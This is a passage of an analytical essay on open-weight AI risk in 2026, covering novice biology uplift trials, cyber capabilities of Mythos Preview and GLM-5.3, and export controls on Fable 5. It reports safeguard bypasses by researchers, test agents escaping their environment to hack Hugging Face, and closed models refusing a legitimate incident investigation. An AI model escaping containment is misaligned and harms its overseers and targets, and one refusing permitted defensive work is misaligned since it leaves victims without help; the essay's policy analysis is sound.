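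The largest test of whether novices can do that is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. The researchers chose tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do these tasks.

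The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial is a better guide to open weights than one with ordinary accounts would have been. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

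The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did, so there was no sign that the models helped on this measure. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but chance could fairly easily explain the difference. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant. People with models also got further through the work and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

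Too few people finished all three core tasks for the main result to be very informative. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to succeed. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI access would make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have made people somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful, but they probably didn't have the dramatic effect that the computer-based tests might suggest.

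### Why the trial says less about today's models

The participants used models from mid-2025. The newest from OpenAI was GPT-5, which they gained access to partway through the trial. In April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's measure of general capability, so anybody can now download a model that may be at least as capable as those in the trial. As far as is publicly known, nobody has repeated the trial in a laboratory with models from 2026.

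Whether newer models would help more depends on why the old ones didn't help. A popular explanation is that the task requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and a chatbot can't easily put into words. The trial somewhat supports this, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. If this explanation is right, better models may not help novices much until they have a better way to show people what to do.

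But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem with DNA assembly. Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. Newer models can fix such errors even if novices are as clumsy as before, but nobody has yet shown that better advice leads to more successful experiments.

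Tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than people hope. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports them. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, although experts had expected novices to struggle because the task depends on tacit knowledge.

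The trial's success rates probably overstate what a lone novice could do, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out a whole project. The trial also didn't include people with scientific training. A model might help them more, because they are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful follow-up questions.

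RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a similar trial for hacking, which AISI commissioned. All 157 participants attempted security challenges, and a randomly chosen half had AI tools. The trial ended in January 2026, three months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it can't measure the uplift from those models or from open models that have caught up with them.

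### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if open models became able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody publishes models of that kind and closed ones have good safeguards. He stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

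Almost all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. Greenblatt puts deaths from COVID at about 30 million and thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic that size by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching the headline figure of 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID. The estimate also depends on how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack, which nobody knows, and on whether a few well-publicised attacks would inspire others.

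In the Forecasting Research Institute study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The respondents overestimated how well novices with AI would do. Their median prediction for the main outcome was 27%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

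Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before respondents saw the trial results and 0.2% afterwards. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

If an uplift of that size did add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk, and each extra outbreak killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 400 deaths a year. If each outbreak was as bad as COVID, the expected toll would be 120,000, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. This calculation covers all AI models, not only open ones, but any such estimate depends heavily on the size of the worst outbreaks, about which there is very little evidence.

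Greenblatt's estimate applies only to models that have passed the threshold, so the trial doesn't refute it. At the time, he gave about a 35% chance that o3 had passed the threshold if used skilfully. The trial's participants had access to o3 and gained little, so 35% now looks too high for novices like them.

He still isn't arguing for a ban, because he thinks releasing the weights at this level would probably do more good than harm. His greater worry is that far more powerful AI will escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects open models to reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Without that benefit, he would consider the releases harmful. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts the other benefits of openness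 are worth that much.

Greenblatt calls the reduction in takeover risk uncertain and doesn't campaign for releasing such models. He would change his mind about models that could speed up AI research considerably or copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

Readers of the essay disagreed with him in both directions. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another noted that terrorists have long had simpler ways to kill many people and seldom use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce probabilities this small. A third reader said that safety researchers mostly used small open models, so they would lose little if companies kept the biggest models closed.

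Greenblatt's number is too uncertain to settle any release decision, and so is the benefit that he sets against it.

### Testing a model as an attacker would change it

Developers can test what an attacker could turn a new model into, though they can't wait for a laboratory trial that takes a year to run and publish. OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models.

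The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The retrained model might let people do a little more in biology than other open models, but OpenAI didn't think it was a substantial advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Directly testing what an attacker could do by retraining the model is a much better basis for releasing weights than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests.

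OpenAI's tests show only what its researchers managed with the time, data and methods they had in 2025. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, using techniques invented later. The tests also measured the model's ability rather than uplift, and OpenAI, which ran them, stood to gain from the release.

OpenAI's comparison with other open models also illustrates the rising baseline. According to Zhang, gpt-oss and the best rival models all scored within a few percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss and also find that the new model adds only a little.

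### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of testing for it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data, training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and checking what the models knew.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topics without hurting their performance on unrelated ones. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times the resistance that existing methods provided when applied after training. This matters for open weights because most safeguards in a downloaded model are easy to remove, whereas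 an attacker has to put missing knowledge back in.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it receives later, for example through a search tool. The models in the experiment were also tiny compared with the largest open-weight ones, which might be better at inferring what the developer left out. Filtering is probably less suited to preventing hacking, because models learn to attack, write and repair software from largely the same material.

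Greenblatt guesses that removing virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. If that is right, filtering is well worth doing, but it wouldn't make a very dangerous model safe to publish. A developer could also filter the open version of a model and give virologists who need it access to a closed, unfiltered version.

### How much confidence the tests can give

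The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which brings together more than 100 independent experts and 30 countries, is cautious about all of these methods. Zhang cites its warning that estimates of marginal risk can mislead because they require agreement on what would happen without the model, which is often hard to establish. The report also concludes that existing tests don't yet give developers enough confidence to decide that a model is too dangerous to publish. It finds it unclear whether companies would keep their voluntary safety commitments under pressure.

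The uncertainty also affects decisions to publish. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model anyway, and it can still add safeguards or withdraw access if it later finds that the danger is real.

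## What happened when a withheld capability appeared in an open model?

Events in 2026 came fairly close to showing what would have happened, for hacking, if a developer had published a model that it chose to withhold. Laboratory trials and forecasts can't show this. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a model because people could use it to hack other people's software. By the end of August, anybody could download an open-weight model that did nearly as well on some of the same tests.

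### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and calls it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, for example to steal files or take over a computer. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is often harder than finding the flaw and takes scarce skill, so a model that does this cheaply could enable many more people to carry out serious attacks.

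Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain that from the beginning the company expected many other models to eventually have the same ability, because AI was improving so fast. It wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had one of those models.

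This case has all three parts of a precautionary rule. The feared damage was severe harm to economies, public safety and national security. The evidence was what the model could do in tests, which AISI's own results supported, and nobody had to wait for a real attack. The remedy was to delay access for most users while a few worked on defences.

Some people disliked the remedy. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer adds that thieves had much more reason to steal Anthropic's weights.

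Others doubted that Mythos was so special. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and the security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, so its claim needs independent confirmation. OpenAI also had a strong cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it made more capable and more permissive that month. These alternatives limited what Anthropic could achieve by acting alone. But OpenAI's model was closed too, so it doesn't show that criminals had an equivalent they could run privately.

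### Finding flaws and fixing them

Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maintainers have confirmed it, written a fix and published it, and users have installed the fix.

The number of flaws repaired matters more than the number found. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders find 10,000 flaws and that attackers who later get an equally good model would find 3,000 of the same ones. If maintainers have fixed half of the 10,000 by then, attackers lose about 1,500 of their 3,000. If maintainers have fixed only a tenth, attackers lose about 300, and the defenders' head start is a fifth as useful.

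Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, keeps a public register that gives some idea of how large the backlog can get. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that on 18 August 2026 the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Z.ai and its partners had disclosed 53 of the findings. The other 2,383, about 98% of the total, were under embargo, meaning the finders were keeping the details private, usually to give maintainers time to write a fix.

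The register doesn't measure repairs directly, since maintainers may fix a flaw during an embargo. noze describes it as a disclosure programme with many contributors, and one security company had submitted 56% of the findings, so it isn't a record of what one model can do. Still, it suggests that defenders with AI can produce reports much faster than anyone can safely publish them.

A published fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about known flaws in Chrome, and it produced a working exploit. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) had predicted that attackers would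 increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws. A large campaign to find flaws could leave people who update slowly worse off for a while, because it gives attackers more published flaws to work from.

### Z.ai's two releases

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and judged it about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

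Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people were worrying about the wrong model. Criminals could run GLM-5.2 privately and use it to manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of an attack. Saxe is right about marginal risk, because a weaker model that criminals have can add more danger than a stronger one they can't get. But GLM-5.2 was still behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both failed all 100 randomly chosen tasks.

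The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that it was trained on their answers, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. If it is true, selling access to a closed model shortens the developer's head start, and restricting access to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, protects more than only keeping the weights private.

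On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, the training that follows the main run. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests, and Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

The base model hadn't changed since June, but by August Z.ai had gotten far more hacking ability out of it and was surprised by how much. Testing GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it couldn't have revealed this ability. An attacker would need a lot of money and expertise to repeat what Z.ai did, though another company or a government could manage it.

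Z.ai then said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai gave selected partners access first and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, describing the arrangement in language that echoed Project Glasswing. Z.ai can enforce the verification rule only on its own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls the arrangement temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

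Two weeks is enough time to discover that a model is dangerous, but rarely enough to make other people's software safe. When noze read the register, the weights were due in about ten days and nearly all the findings were still under embargo. A longer wait would also have had some financial cost for Z.ai. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that public test scores directly affect the company's share price, and that the company needs good scores to keep raising money.

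### Three assessments of GLM-5.3

CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular, a company that researches AI security, each tested GLM-5.3 that autumn.

| Assessor | What it tested | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 September | Cyber capability overall | The most capable open-weight model to date | Leading US models about four months ahead |
| Anthropic, 29 September | Building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
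| Anthropic, 29 September | Taking full control of a program (internal test) | 4% | Mythos: 6% |
| Irregular, October | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests |

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose political leaders want American AI to win. In an earlier announcement about the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI described its task as evaluating "adversary AI", and the Commerce Secretary celebrated American dominance. This interest could bias an assessment in either direction. The government might want the gap to look large to show American dominance, or want Chinese models to look dangerous to discourage people from using them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives an independent estimate of the gap from Epoch AI that is longer than CAISI's, so CAISI doesn't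 seem to have exaggerated the American lead.

Anthropic had more at stake. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, wants governments to regulate AI, and is considering a stock market flotation, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out. A dangerous open model also helps Anthropic justify its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also had a reason not to make the claim, because it meant announcing that a free competitor nearly matches a model the company has treated as exceptional.

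On Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%, and chance could explain the whole difference. If the attempts were independent, the data would fit anything from GLM-5.3 being about 3 percentage points better to Mythos Preview being about 6 points better. On the internal test, the success rates were so low that a difference of two percentage points means very little. GLM-5.3 differed more clearly from the other two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored zero.

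Anthropic ran these tests in isolated environments, where nobody was defending the software. It also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for previously unknown flaws, and they found exploitable ones in a browser and in several drivers. This is better evidence about real attacks than a benchmark, but skilled researchers were steering the model, and a novice might have got much less out of it.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes longer tasks that Irregular gave the model. These scenarios were drawn from real incidents and required it to choose a path through a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex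 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cautions that the tests weren't identical. The standard for completion was also generous, because a model had to succeed only once, even out of many attempts.

Irregular is an AI security business, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. But it also published a finding that makes GLM-5.3 look less capable. In separate tests, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code that it remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change, but this doesn't help it find a real flaw that has been there since the code was written. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization may inflate the scores of both open and closed models.

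The three assessments are easier to reconcile if building a single exploit and carrying out a whole attack are different skills. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits but was well behind the best closed models at carrying out whole attacks. AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which trailed by more on long attacks than on short tasks. Irregular says closed models began to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

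The three assessors agree more closely about the safeguards. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, although it resisted manipulation somewhat better than other Chinese open models. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude. GLM-5.3 as released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware, but it refused only 6% of them after Anthropic's researchers altered its weights. It refused none of Irregular's tasks. Z.ai's safety work in those two weeks may have helped with casual misuse, but it left little protection against anyone trying to get around the safeguards.

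GLM-5.3 is still expensive to run. Tom's Hardware notes that an altered copy needs an enormous amount of computing power to work at a useful speed. That probably excludes many amateurs, but not organised criminals or states.

### What the head start bought

About twenty weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. Open models had therefore caught up on exploit-building at the early end of the range that the usual lag implied.

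During those weeks defenders could use Mythos Preview, while attackers had only weaker open models or monitored closed ones. Anthropic already thought the model was dangerous, so the benefit of waiting came from what defenders did to make the eventual spread less harmful. This differs from what economists call option value, which comes from making a better decision later. Such a delay can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything about the model, but it is worth very little if maintainers don't use the time to fix things.

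For the same reason, the benefit doesn't disappear when an open model catches up. A flaw that maintainers fixed in June stays fixed in September, at least for people who update. Defenders with access to newer closed models can also keep looking for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. As Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, defenders can also use GLM-5.3 itself, including those Anthropic never invited into Project Glasswing.

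Lawfare is more pessimistic about restrictions. It argues that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everybody to have one on their desk, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems. The twenty weeks support the prediction that the capability would spread, but they don't show that delaying it was pointless, since governments and companies need time to make those improvements. In July AISI gave defenders the same reason to hurry when it warned that the capabilities of the best closed systems might become available without the same safeguards.

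How much the head start reduced harm depends on how many of the flaws maintainers fixed, how many users installed the fixes, and how many of the same flaws attackers would have found. A count of discoveries doesn't measure any of these. Project Glasswing gave defenders a real opportunity, but the public figures don't show how well defenders used it.

### Lambert's quiet autumn

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people exaggerated the danger. On 6 October he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview so frightening, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump. Blanco (2026) reports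 in *GLM-5.3* that, as of that date, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its release.

Lambert (2026) is right that the most alarming claims were testable. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. If a model of this kind could cripple essential services within weeks, everybody would notice, even if investigators couldn't tell which model the attackers had used. By early October, no such collapse had followed the release of GLM-5.3, so anyone who predicted one should now be less confident.

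But by the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared in August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to look for flaws for twenty weeks. If they had fixed many of the worst ones, a quiet September is partly what the restriction was meant to achieve, and the same model might have done more damage in April. Lambert's argument about a leaked Mythos depends on this work having made little difference.

The lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence about attacks that are serious but not catastrophic. Nobody else sees what criminals do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and an exploit written by a model may look just like one written by a person. For the public to learn that the model was used, the victim has to notice the attack, investigate it, find some trace of the model and be willing to talk about it. This can take months, and Lambert was writing less than six weeks after the release.

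Six weeks of silence may prove little, as a hypothetical example shows. If attackers had used GLM-5.3 in three serious attacks during that time, and investigators had a 10% chance of publicly naming the model in each case by 6 October, the chance of hearing nothing would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Someone who initially thought three attacks and no attacks were equally likely should lower their estimate for three attacks only from 50% to about 42%. Nobody knows the true chance of attribution, but it would have to be much higher than 10% for the silence to be strong evidence against such attacks.

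The autumn was quiet until later in October. Lambert describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", that included some affecting GitLab. He also mentions a security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and reports that incident responders were under strain. On 30 October he wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He added that he wasn't a cybersecurity expert and that "fine" might not have been the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software.

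It is hard to tell what these events mean for GLM-5.3, because one can't tell from a disclosure alone whether a person or a model found the flaw. Some of the rush may have come from defenders, since Project Glasswing and Z.ai's programme had both accumulated many findings that would eventually have to be published. Lambert sees the busy responders as a sign that the system is working, but they could equally be a sign that twenty weeks was too short.

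Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on the Firefox browser, but Lambert points out that a real attacker would have needed to do several other things before anyone got hurt. This fits Irregular's results, in which GLM-5.3 usually failed to complete a whole attack.

### Which outcomes would settle the argument

A year with few attacks could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, as supporters of the restriction can argue, or that there was never much danger, as its opponents can. The total number of attacks can't show which explanation is right. Comparing the software that Project Glasswing covered with similar software that it didn't would be more informative.

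| Attacks on software that Glasswing covered | Attacks on similar software that it didn't cover | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No clear rise | Clear rise | The danger was real and the head start worked |
| Clear rise | Clear rise | The danger was real, but maintainers or users fixed too little in time |
| No clear rise | No clear rise | The danger was exaggerated, or attackers were slow to use the model |

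The comparison would have to use changes in the number of attacks since August, because attackers have always preferred the critical software that Glasswing was likely to cover. It would also need to account for when maintainers published fixes and roughly how many users installed them. Even then, attacks might rise for other reasons, such as misuse of newer closed models, so investigators would have to look for evidence that attackers were using an open model.

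The second outcome is the most awkward for both sides, because it would show that Lambert had underestimated the danger and that Anthropic's restriction had only postponed it. The sensible response would probably be to spend more on repairs during the next head start, since one developer can't guarantee a longer delay.

The third would take the longest to establish. Attackers need time to buy hardware and build tools around a new model, so a few months without a rise in attacks wouldn't show whether they couldn't do much with GLM-5.3 or hadn't yet tried. If attacks still hadn't risen after a year or two of careful incident reporting, the case for restricting the next model with similar abilities would be much weaker. Anthropic's decision in April could still have been right, because it had strong test results, no open model was close behind, and it couldn't have known what attackers would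 do.

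## Does precaution also count against closed models, and who must prove what?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it kept the model from most software defenders as well as from attackers. Sunstein's objection that precautions create their own risks therefore applies to closed models too. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed some of those risks in practice.

### Defenders who couldn't get help

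In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use an AI model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant giving the model real attack commands and exploit code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the commercial models the company tried first blocked its requests to analyze the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the attacker's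 data or the stolen credentials to another company.

AI researcher Andrew Ng saw the incident as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. He points out in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model carried out the attack and other closed models then refused to help the victim. Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion, although its business depends on open models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers, but said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

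Hugging Face's conclusion fits the evidence better. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation, although it was some way behind the best closed models. The incident therefore supports having a capable open model available, but it doesn't show that developers should publish their most dangerous models. Keeping control of the weights also let OpenAI deactivate and encrypt an unreleased model after it took part in the attack, which nobody could have done with a published one.

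Refusals like these are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and some that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 1,000 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. Widening the margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests and refuses 9,000 more legitimate ones. That may be worth it if one of those nine attackers would have shut down a power grid, but not if all nine could get the same answer from a free model.

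A developer could reduce this drawback by verifying defenders and giving them a less restricted model. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had registered before the attack. Even then, it would have had to send the stolen credentials to someone else.

Other complaints are less well documented. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, repeated a claim that the open-weight Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. The claim came from one developer who used Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so it doesn't measure how often closed models refuse to help defenders.

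### Two models switched off for everyone

Customers of a closed model can also lose it altogether. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

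On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 was precautionary, since nobody had reported an attack. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, leaving Fable 5 online added almost no risk from this bypass.

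Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts largely agreed. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, called the government's response "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. He suggested to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that officials had either overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or wanted an excuse to punish a company the administration disliked. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which, because the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it.

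The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had consistently held that using software over the internet wasn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5's users regained access the next day. The Commerce Secretary wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to DW. Anthropic had also added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

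The government could do this only because Fable 5 was closed. A hospital running Kimi K2.7 on its own machines would have been unaffected. The ability to switch off a dangerous model is a large part of the safety case for keeping it closed, but it also lets a company or government take away a useful model by mistake.

Stamos thought it lucky that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, because few organisations had come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could do far more damage. Customers can protect themselves by arranging a second supplier or keeping an open model in reserve, though many won't pay for a backup until they have lost access to a model they rely on.

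A developer can also change a closed model without telling its customers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". People who run their own copy of a model at least know that the developer can't change it.

### Power in a few hands

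Some advocates of open weights worry more about who will hold power if AI becomes essential to the economy. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a handful of companies. Scott Alexander similarly thinks open weights could make the difference between living as free yeomen and living as corporate serfs, as he writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026).

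How much would publishing one more model help to prevent this? Open models that trail closed ones by a few months already give customers an alternative, which limits what closed developers can charge or demand. Open models would do less to limit the power of a company that used its best models mainly to build better ones.

Publishing those models might not help much either. When Alexander wrote *Should AI Be Open?*, he assumed that anyone with a copy of an advanced AI could become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it, because training takes so much computing power. The AI Frontiers commentator concedes that perhaps only a few rich companies will be able to build frontier models, and that they may not keep publishing them.

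Open weights could also lead to concentrated power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that if open models become dangerous enough, governments will try to regain control by other means, such as mass surveillance. In that case, he thinks people would have stayed freer if nobody had released the models.

Neither side can put a reliable probability on its forecast. Concentrated power still belongs in a precautionary assessment because it could be serious and hard to reverse. But anyone who cites it as a reason to publish a particular model should explain what the release would change, and anyone who wants to withhold the model should explain which attacks withholding it would prevent.

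### Safety research that needs the weights

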